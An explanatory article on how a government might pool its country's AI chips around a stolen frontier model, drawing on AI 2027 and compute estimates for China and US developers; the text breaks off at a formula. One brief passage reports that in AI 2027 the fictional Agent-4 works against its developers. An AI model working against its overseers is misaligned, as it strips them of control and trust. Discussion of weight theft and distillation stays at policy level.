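# Pooling a nation's AI compute into one project after stealing a frontier model

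## What it means to pool a nation's AI chips around a stolen model

In some published forecasts of AI development, including the scenario *AI 2027*, a government steals a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, from a foreign company. It also gathers its own companies' chips, electricity and researchers into one project that builds on the stolen model. This gathering can begin before the theft, as it does in *AI 2027*. Pooling chips means that a government places computing capacity belonging to many owners under a single AI project. By pooling, a country with far fewer chips than its rival might still keep pace with the rival's best company, because competing firms split the rival's larger stock. In these forecasts, China usually steals the model from a US company.

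### What a thief gets, and what the thief still has to buy

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy, the software and suitable chips can run the model or train it further. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. A thief gets the weights without making those investments. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, cited an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million.

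Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that do this work. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the rated processing speed of one Nvidia H100. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts that speed at about a thousand trillion operations a second. A chip rated at half that speed counts as half an H100e. The unit suits training best, because when a model generates text, the speed of a chip's memory tends to matter more than the speed of its arithmetic. Dean uses a measure of memory instead for those calculations.

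Inference is the running of a trained model, for customers or for the developer's own research. Every new question requires more inference, and stealing the model does not reduce the amount needed. The chips must also have enough memory to hold the model. Dean considers a hypothetical model with ten trillion weights, which takes up 5 terabytes of chip memory even when compressed. An H100 holds about 90 gigabytes, so one working instance would need about 56 H100s for the weights alone, plus memory for the text it is processing. An instance can handle many tasks at once, which reduces the number of chips needed per task, but a thief with only ten chips could do very little with the model.

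The number of copies a thief can run matters as much as the ability to run one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth of the copies. The same chips also handle fewer tasks if the model reasons at length before it answers. If each task takes a hundred times more computation, they can handle only one per cent as many. Ord argues that if progress comes mainly from long reasoning, weights become less worth stealing, because anyone using the model at scale would spend far more on running it than the developer spent on training it.

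To build the next model, the thief also needs the techniques used to make the stolen one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights, which are a discrete digital object, with the techniques and design know-how behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and the heads of staff. Careful study of the weights reveals some of those techniques. The thief has to work out others by experiment, and experiments use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined one American and two Chinese developers and found that the final training runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The companies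 spent the rest on trial runs, on generating artificial training data, and on models they never released.

A thief might need less experimentation than the victim did, because a follower who can see what works at the frontier should be able to skip many dead ends. MiniMax's higher figure fits that expectation, but Z.ai's figure does not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the point, so it is unclear how much experimentation a stolen model would save.

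### A country's chips and a project's chips

The relevant measure in a race to build the next AI model is how much compute each country's best-supplied project can use. This can be far less than the country's total compute, which comparisons of AI power often use instead.

In an invented example, Country A has 100 units of compute and Country B has 20. Country A's largest AI developer uses 20 units, its competitors share 40, and the remaining 40 go to everything else, including cloud customers, advertising systems, universities, and smaller firms. If Country B divides its chips in the same proportions, its largest developer has 4 units, a fifth as many as Country A's. If Country B's government instead pools all the country's chips into one project, that project has 20 units, as many as Country A's largest developer.

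| Units of compute | Country A | Country B, divided | Country B, fully pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest project | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Other AI developers | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| All other uses | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| National total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Country B has not gained a single chip, and its one project is now level with Country A's largest firm. The general condition is short:

pooled fraction × the country's share of world compute ≥ the leading developer's share of world compute

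The pooled fraction is the part of the country's compute that the single project controls. The leading developer's share is the part of the world's compute that the best-supplied developer in the victim country uses. If other countries hold another 80 units, the world total is 200 units and each side of the inequality is 10%.

The zeros in the last column depend on a pooled fraction of one, which is a strong assumption. In the real case, it would mean that no Chinese bank, hospital or shopping site keeps an AI chip for its own purposes. With a fraction of one half, Country B's project has 10 units, half as many as its rival. The project also falls behind if Country A's leading developer grows faster than the chip supply around it, or if Country A's firms combine. In all these cases, Country A still has its other 80 units.

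How much compute a leading developer uses is harder to establish than how many chips a country has, because the companies that own chips often aren't the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of that compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers, all of them American companies or parts of one, together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute is therefore divided in the way the argument for pooling assumes, although OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share, according to the same analysis.

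Equal compute need not mean equal research, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving users. A state project with 20 units and no customers could put twice as many chips into research as a firm of the same size that splits its chips this way. The project would lose this advantage if the firm stopped serving customers, which it might do if it believed it was in a race.

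### Degrees of pooling

In the loosest form of pooling, firms keep their own chips and staff but share their results, so that ten companies do not each repeat the same failed experiment. Much of this sharing already happens in China. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' code and weights, and other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong credits this openness with helping Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. However, it does not increase the number of chips used for any one model, and foreign rivals can read what Chinese firms publish. A government with a stolen model would presumably want firms to share their results privately.

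A state can go further by allocating computing time. Owners keep their machines, but an official body decides whose work runs on them. This can raise the pooled fraction well above zero. Ord notes that inference is much easier than training to spread across separate sites, so time allocated at many sites could run copies of a stolen model long before it could train a large successor.

In the most complete form of pooling, one organisation holds the chips, the sites and the staff. It can move machines and power to where the project needs them, choose one set of software, and assign formerly competing researchers to the same problem. Dean's forecast that China will unify its compute "towards a single national AI effort" suggests this arrangement. The calculation above also fits it best, because it treats all 20 units as though one manager could use them for one purpose. This form has the largest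 drawbacks too, because the state has to take assets away from firms that are using them and loses the variety of approaches that competition produces.

### Theft and distillation

Public argument in 2026 about China "stealing" American AI has mostly been about distillation, not the theft of a model itself. In distillation, developers put questions to a powerful "teacher" model, keep the useful answers, and train a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive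 query.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. They were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models, and that it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this wording stops short of alleging that the government directed it.

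China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) calls distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use, including American ones that distil Chinese models. The ministry called the allegations baseless and threatened countermeasures. The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected to the use of unauthorised access, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, to obtain capabilities those companies restrict. The ministry's defence of distillation largely does not address that complaint.

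The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

Distillation and theft of weights differ greatly for the purposes of pooling. A distilled student picks up selected skills but not the teacher's full capabilities, whereas a copy of the weights is the model itself. A provider that spots distillation can close the accounts involved, but it cannot recall a copied file. Distillation also works only on models that a company lets outsiders query, and the models that matter most in the forecasts are ones that a developer keeps for its own use. Someone who stole such a model could also distil from it at home without limits, paying only for inference.

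### Why a model that can do research changes the stakes

A thief who wanted only a better chatbot would gain a modest head start, because an ordinary stolen model loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer two years behind the thief could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the compute.

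A stolen model that can do AI research gives the thief labour as well as a product. Copies of the model, called automated researchers, can propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results with little human help. The thief can put them to work on a successor at once, and they are as skilled as the victim's. Forecasters express the effect as a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the multiplier would be 4 in early 2027 and rise steeply after that. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* identifies internal models that power AI research and development as particularly valuable targets.

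Ord describes one way such a model might improve its successor, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The developers took a model that judged moves by something like intuition and let it search thousands of possible continuations before each move. This version was stronger but needed much more compute to run. They had two copies of it play 25,000 games, then trained the model to predict, without searching, the moves that the search would have chosen. They then ran the search with the improved model and repeated the process. With language models, long reasoning could take the place of search. Each cycle distills the model's own best work, with no outside teacher, and uses a great deal of inference.

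The scarce input then shifts from researchers to chips. In Dean's breakdown of a leading company's compute for late 2027, running the automated researchers takes 6%, while their experiments take 35%, up from 4% in 2024. Dean deliberately keeps the first figure low, because more researchers would only produce more ideas waiting for machines to test them on. Dean labels these shares as guesses, but if they are roughly right, two projects with the same weights will differ mainly in how many experiments they can run. In the invented example above, the pooled project can run five times as many as Country B's largest firm could have run alone.

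## Forecasts in which a state pools its compute around stolen weights

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows such a contest month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as their best guess at how AI that outperforms people might arrive. They invented an American leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Its American competitors trail it by three to nine months. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after the pooling and the theft.

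### The China strand of *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That is 3 million H100 equivalents, twice what it had a year earlier. Huawei's chips account for about 800,000 of the increase, smuggled Nvidia chips for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. China's leader has long been suspicious of software companies, but now commits to a national AI effort and starts to nationalise AI research.

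At first the companies share only ideas, because their machines are busy with existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between sites. One campus might train a new model while another generates training data and a third runs experiments. Over about a year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers. The collective now uses almost half of China's compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

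The figures are not higher in the scenario because many existing chips are already in use, for example running social networks' recommendation systems, and many sit in small, scattered clusters. Some companies also ordered new chips for other purposes and do not want to give them all up. China therefore pools compute mainly by redirecting new chips, and leaves much of its existing stock in place. This works quickly only when the stock is growing fast, and in the scenario China's compute doubles between early 2026 and February 2027.

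DeepCent's models are also worse than OpenBrain's and so help less with research, which more chips do not fix. Chinese spies already collect OpenBrain's techniques routinely. Stealing the weights is harder, and the planners think they may manage it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Russia also tries and fails. Its spies obtain American research secrets, but according to the forecast, these are of little use to a country without a notable AI project.

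Pooling then helps with defence. The US President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because 40% of China's compute, about 2 million H100e, is by now in the zone, where engineers have cut the outside connections. But concentrating compute there also makes the zone a single point of failure. In one of the endings, American hacking and the precautions against it slow DeepCent by about a quarter.

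DeepCent also has to run Agent-2 on a mix of chips that are, on average, worse than OpenBrain's and harder to connect. AI 2027 allows about a month for this because its authors expect Agent-2 to do much of the engineering. The plot depends heavily on this delay being short. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March and Agent-4 by September, so a delay of half a year would leave DeepCent with a model two generations old.

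By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute. DeepCent's research progress multiplier is 10, against 25 for OpenBrain, and it is two months behind. China has also lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, so DeepCent must now train its own models.

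The theft keeps DeepCent in the race, but the scenario's multipliers suggest that its technical gap with OpenBrain has grown, even though its lag has shrunk from six months in mid-2026 to two. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so in those two months it made between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. In 2026, with a multiplier between 1.5 and 2, a six-month lead was worth at most a year of ordinary progress.

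The endings differ in what OpenBrain does after its staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. If OpenBrain carries on, DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China offers large concessions for a treaty, which Washington refuses. If OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a safer but weaker model, its lead shrinks. The American government consolidates its own companies' compute in November to protect the remaining lead, but by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's.

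### Why the pooled project still loses

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team did much of the compute forecast early, before much of the plot, and carried it over into the scenario. The forecast therefore helps explain why China loses.

Dean expects China's share of world compute to stay roughly flat, at 12% to 14%, from 2024 to the end of 2027. The world's stock grows about tenfold in this forecast, and smuggling and domestic production let China keep up. The large change is that China devotes 90% of its chips to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, which gives the Chinese effort 12% of the world's compute.

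The leading American company is also concentrating compute over the same period, through ordinary commercial growth. Dean uses OpenAI as the example and forecasts that its share of compute will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. By then, Google's AI development has 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. If China pooled its compute, it would tie with xAI for third place among the world's AI developers.

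Dean's forecast contains two different starting points for 2024, which makes it harder to tell how large a reorganisation Dean has in mind. In one passage, China devotes 20% of its 14% share of world compute to advanced AI, which is about 3% of the world total. In another, it devotes 40% of a 13% share, which would be about 5%, but Dean gives the result as 2%. The endpoint is 90% in both cases, but reaching it is a larger political task from 20%, where the state has to redirect 70% of the country's compute, than from 40%, where it has to redirect half.

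As much as a third of the compute that Dean attributes to China may be in other countries, which poses a further difficulty. Dean's estimate of 14% adds the compute owned by China's four largest technology companies, which is 9% of the world total, to half of the compute owned outside the United States and China. Dean includes that half because Malaysia and Singapore have many data centres, whose chips Dean thinks Chinese companies probably use remotely or smuggle home. Beijing could tell its companies what to run on the chips abroad, but it could not order those chips into a guarded zone at Tianwan, and the host governments could switch them off.

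Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied with a simpler calculation in an essay, *Why America Wins*. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027. In its forecast, China gathers 10% of the world total into one project, while the leading American company grows from the 10–15% it had when the essay appeared to 15–20%, and America keeps a modest lead.

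The authors stress that China loses in this forecast even though their assumptions favour it. They assume that the United States continues to enforce its chip controls poorly, and that China centralises almost all its compute while America centralises hardly any. China starts centralising in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. They argue that if any of these assumptions fails, the American lead widens.

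| Forecast | China's share of world compute | Pooled project's share | Leading US developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2027, main text | 10% | nearly 10% | 20% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2027, footnote | 10% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 13% | 12% | 20% |
| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins*, 2026–27 | 15% | 10% | 15–20% |

The concession is smaller than it sounds, because 10 of China's 15 percentage points of world compute is two thirds of its total, well short of "almost all". If China pooled 90% of its compute, it would have 13.5% of the world's, close to the bottom of the range for the American leader. If it pooled everything, it would match a leader with 15%. The essay's verdict depends on a third of China's compute staying outside the project, and on how fast the American leader grows.

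AI 2027 gives two figures for DeepCent's share of China's compute. In the main text, almost all of it works for DeepCent by August 2027. In a footnote, 60% is in the Centralized Development Zone and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work, for a total of 75%. The lower figure may be closer to the scenario's actual estimate of what is achievable, because the scenario applies nearly the same limit to the United States. When the US government consolidates compute in the second ending, OpenBrain ends up with 50% of the world's compute, out of the 70% that the country holds. The rest is too scattered, too important to other users or too hard to secure.

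With the August figures, though, China could not close the gap even by pooling all its compute, because its entire stock is half the size of OpenBrain's. Anyone who disputes the outcome has to dispute China's 10% share of world compute or OpenBrain's 20%. For the second, less familiar figure to hold, one American company would have to quadruple its share of a fast-growing world total in three years.

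In its short summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says the Tianwan zone has 10% of world compute, "similar to a single top U.S. AI lab". But in the full text, the zone has about 6% in August 2027, less than a third of OpenBrain's share.

### Could talent make up for chips?

Critics of the scenario also pointed out that China graduates twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering as the United States, and that better algorithms can make up for missing chips. *Why America Wins* replies, in part, that algorithmic secrets leak in every direction through published papers, staff who change employers and espionage, so neither country can keep a large algorithmic lead for long.

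The more important answer is that researchers need compute to run experiments. In the paper's model, AI increased the supply of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones, but progress became only 25 times faster because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas. A two- to fourfold advantage in human talent would matter very little by comparison. According to the paper, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

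This reasoning also explains why theft matters in the forecast. A country without automated researchers could not match a 25-fold speed-up, however many chips it pooled, so China has to obtain a model that can automate research to remain a contender. Once both countries have one, their relative progress depends on how many experiments they can run, and therefore on their chips. If clever researchers can learn more from small experiments than the forecast assumes, compute is less of a bottleneck, and a project with half as much would trail by less.

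### A close race without theft or pooling

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China doesn't steal weights or pool its compute in either scenario.

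In the second scenario, China gets there by other routes. Chinese developers distil American models and use them as research tools. They train on smuggled chips and, remotely, on American chips in data centres abroad. US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Weak controls on chipmaking equipment and looser rules on chip sales also help. Chinese companies remain separate, and the state contributes mainly by spreading AI through the economy, the government and the armed forces.

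Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject because it competes with Chinese developers. It has publicly condemned their distillation of American models, and its essay calls for tighter controls on chips and access to models. The two scenarios describe what might happen depending on whether the US government follows that advice. They are better read as an argument for a policy than as a forecast, and Anthropic gives no probability for either.

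Still, the lag of a few months in the second scenario is about the same as the two or three months in *AI 2027* and the three to six months in *Why America Wins*. China can apparently stay that close without a stolen model or a national project, at least while American companies sell access to their best models. Theft becomes important in the forecasts once the leader withholds its best model from distillers, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Until then, a state whose companies were keeping up by distillation might see little reason to prepare a theft.

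The two organisations largely agree about compute. Anthropic argues that a lead in chips turns into a lead in algorithms, because more chips allow more experiments, and that this effect will strengthen as AI takes over research. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its export controls. The ratio is 7 to 1 for August 2027 in *AI 2027* and 5 to 1 in *Why America Wins*. At 11 to 1, China's fully pooled compute would only match that of an American developer with one eleventh of US compute, and OpenBrain, the leading American developer in *AI 2027*, has two sevenths.

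### What a story can establish

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, including how far governments would get involved, but filled in many details they considered individually unlikely. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the specific goals the scenario gave them, and that no other specific guess was more likely.

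The same problem affects the China strand, which needs five things to happen. China's leaders must decide to pool, and most of the chips must be available within about a year. The theft must succeed, the stolen model must run well on Chinese hardware, and it must be good enough to speed up research. If each step had a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 17%. The 70% figure is invented, but it illustrates how a path can be more likely than any other path and still be improbable.

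Writing a story out in full tests whether its parts fit together. Some parts of *AI 2027* fit well. For example, DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain, which matches the stated lag. The pooled fraction is less consistent, given as "almost all" in one place and three quarters in another. Failing to write a story can also be informative. Lifland said that he and his coauthors tried for some time to write an ending in which the leader could slow down for longer than a few months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it believable to them.

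Both endings of the story include the pooling and the theft, so neither shows how DeepCent would have done with the chips alone or the weights alone. Agent-2 tripled the speed of algorithmic research at OpenBrain, while pooling gives one Chinese project about ten times the compute that *Why America Wins* assigns to DeepSeek, the real company that most resembles DeepCent. These figures give only a sense of scale, because there is no simple way to convert a gain in research speed into an equivalent gain in compute.

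Tabletop exercises could in principle help with this. Players take the roles of governments and companies and respond to one another's moves, and organisers can run the same situation many times. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*, which suggests that its authors considered other courses of events. But the scenario does not report how often the players representing China chose to pool compute or steal a model, or how they fared when they did, so the exercises provide no separate result to compare with it.

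The authors also regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than forecast. The pooling begins in the better-grounded period, but the authors had to guess at it, because it depends on a decision by a few people in Beijing that could not be predicted from trends such as chip production.

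### Later revisions

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the story, an AI that can do all the work of a company's best programmer arrives in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median estimate for such an AI was 2030. In July 2025 the authors changed their forecasting model, which pushed its median later by a year and a half.

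Their estimates have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project again moved its forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that AI had been progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. These forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

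The authors graded their account of China in the same update. They judged their estimate that China lagged by about six months to be roughly right, since one index of model capability showed a lag of about seven months. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, though they admitted they did not have a very good sense of it. They considered the pooling predicted for mid-2026 more of a miss, because as far as they could tell it had not happened.

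That missed prediction matters more if the rest of the timetable holds. In the scenario, China starts pooling about nine months before OpenBrain automates coding and needs most of the following year to finish. If China has not yet started and AI automates coding in 2027 or 2028, China will have a shorter head start than in the scenario, or none.

A longer wait before AI begins to accelerate its own development would help China in ways unrelated to pooling. The forecasters expect that if America's enforcement of its export controls remains mediocre, China may make advanced chips in significant numbers by the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay that until the late 2030s. They also think China's advantage in electricity, which matters little while chips are the scarce input, would matter more by then. They agree with their critics that China will be in a strong position if the acceleration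 does not begin until the 2030s.

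## How a pooled China compares in chips with one US developer and with all of them

*AI 2027* gave China 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and the leading American developer 20%, and those shares largely determined the outcome of the race. Researchers have since used sales reports, court cases and disclosures of electricity use to estimate the real quantities at the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the best-supplied developer, had about 1.7 million H100e. Most estimates for China fall between 1 million and 3 million. Much of the difference depends on whether the count includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

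### Chips inside China

The lowest count is based on sales and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, or slightly more than 1 million out of about 20 million H100e. Official purchases from Nvidia account for about 400,000 H100e, and Huawei's Ascend chips make up most of the rest. Epoch AI infers the Nvidia figure mainly from Nvidia's reported revenue from chips it designed for the Chinese market, and it assigns every Huawei chip to China because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The count omits smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon.

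The world total also has errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and removed about 1 million H100e from the total, which was about as much as its estimate of all the compute China owned.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing or were on their way to China, which total nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two alleged schemes account for about nine tenths of that total, which is then scaled up on the assumption that about a quarter of such traffic comes to light. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number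 is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

That range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had the same problem when it earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Aqib Zakaria tried to count everything at once in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on China and technology.

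| Source of China's compute | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows, which cover chips in China, add up to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar total of 1.86 million H100e, which combines about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, based on its smuggling report, with the median estimate for smuggled chips. The two totals are only partly independent, because Zakaria took the Nvidia and Huawei sales figures from Epoch AI.

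ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino that started from workloads instead of chips. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, video ranking, surveillance and other AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle almost half the time, so these services need about 431,000, and training needs another 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment. Dividing the combined 559,000 by 20% gave 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Using 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

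The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's method appears to count idle time twice. The 20% is meant to be the share of chips in use at any moment, but Corvino applies it to a figure that already includes idle chips. Only about 270,000 H100e are in use on average, counting training spread over the year, and dividing that by 20% gives a total of about 1.4 million.

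The newest count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records. It puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. China's share is twice the 5% in the ownership count, but most of the gap closes after adding smuggled chips (about 3% of the world total, by Epoch AI's median estimate) and the smaller Chinese chipmakers in Zakaria's count (about 1%), which bring the 5% to about 9%. Customs records can also reveal trade that sales reports miss. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

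### Why older estimates gave China 15%

*Why America Wins* put China's share at 15% in 2024, and Dean put it at 14%. Part of the difference comes from what they counted, since Dean's figure includes chips in other countries and falls to 9% without them.

The rest of the world also bought chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. A country with 1 million H100e at the end of 2024 would have held about 15% of the total, falling to 5% a year later if it bought no more. China did add chips in 2025, but in April the United States restricted sales of the H20, the main Nvidia chip still available to Chinese buyers. After the United States relented in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

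China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the unit. The *Europe 2031* compute forecast puts it at 11.5% measured by electricity use and about 5% measured in H100e. Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of calculation, so a comparison in gigawatts overstates China's share.

Some estimates rely on lists of the data centres researchers can find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures from one such list as lower bounds, because the list covers only verified systems and China discloses little.

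The Chinese government's own figure of 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second, does not fit into this comparison, partly because a chip can do more operations a second when each one uses shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the same chip manages about half as many with 16-bit numbers. The government's total would therefore equal about 0.95 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.9 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. The total also does not show how much of the capacity comes from chips that could train a frontier model.

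### Chips Beijing could not seize

Beijing could seize chips inside China, including smuggled ones, but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad, many of which are in Malaysia. Zakaria's estimate for rented compute depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the total between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure. The lower figure is the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure is an estimate of all the compute available to rent. To reach it, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, subtracts the chips that belong to Chinese buyers and to companies without a cloud business, then subtracts those that American AI developers already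 use and makes some further deductions.

Running a stolen model on rented machines would also be risky. The project would have to copy the weights onto servers that often belong to American companies, and the owner might discover them and cut off access.

Rented chips could still help indirectly. If Chinese companies served more of their ordinary customers from Malaysia, they could release chips at home for the project. If the state took 90% of a domestic stock of 1 million H100e, only 100,000 would remain for everything else, but Chinese AI services use 237,000, according to Corvino's workload figures. The government would have to move more than half of those services abroad or shut them down. China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data overseas would make moving them harder.

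### What the American developers have

Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e of compute, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. The total for these five American developers is 6.13 million, about six times the lowest count for China.

The figure for OpenAI is among the better supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales and the power each type of chip needs. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing gave 1.64 million H100e. The main number behind Anthropic's figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e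 because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses.

The parent companies and cloud providers hold much more. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, more than most estimates of China's entire supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

### The pooling calculation

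The compute available to a pooled project is

P = f × e × S

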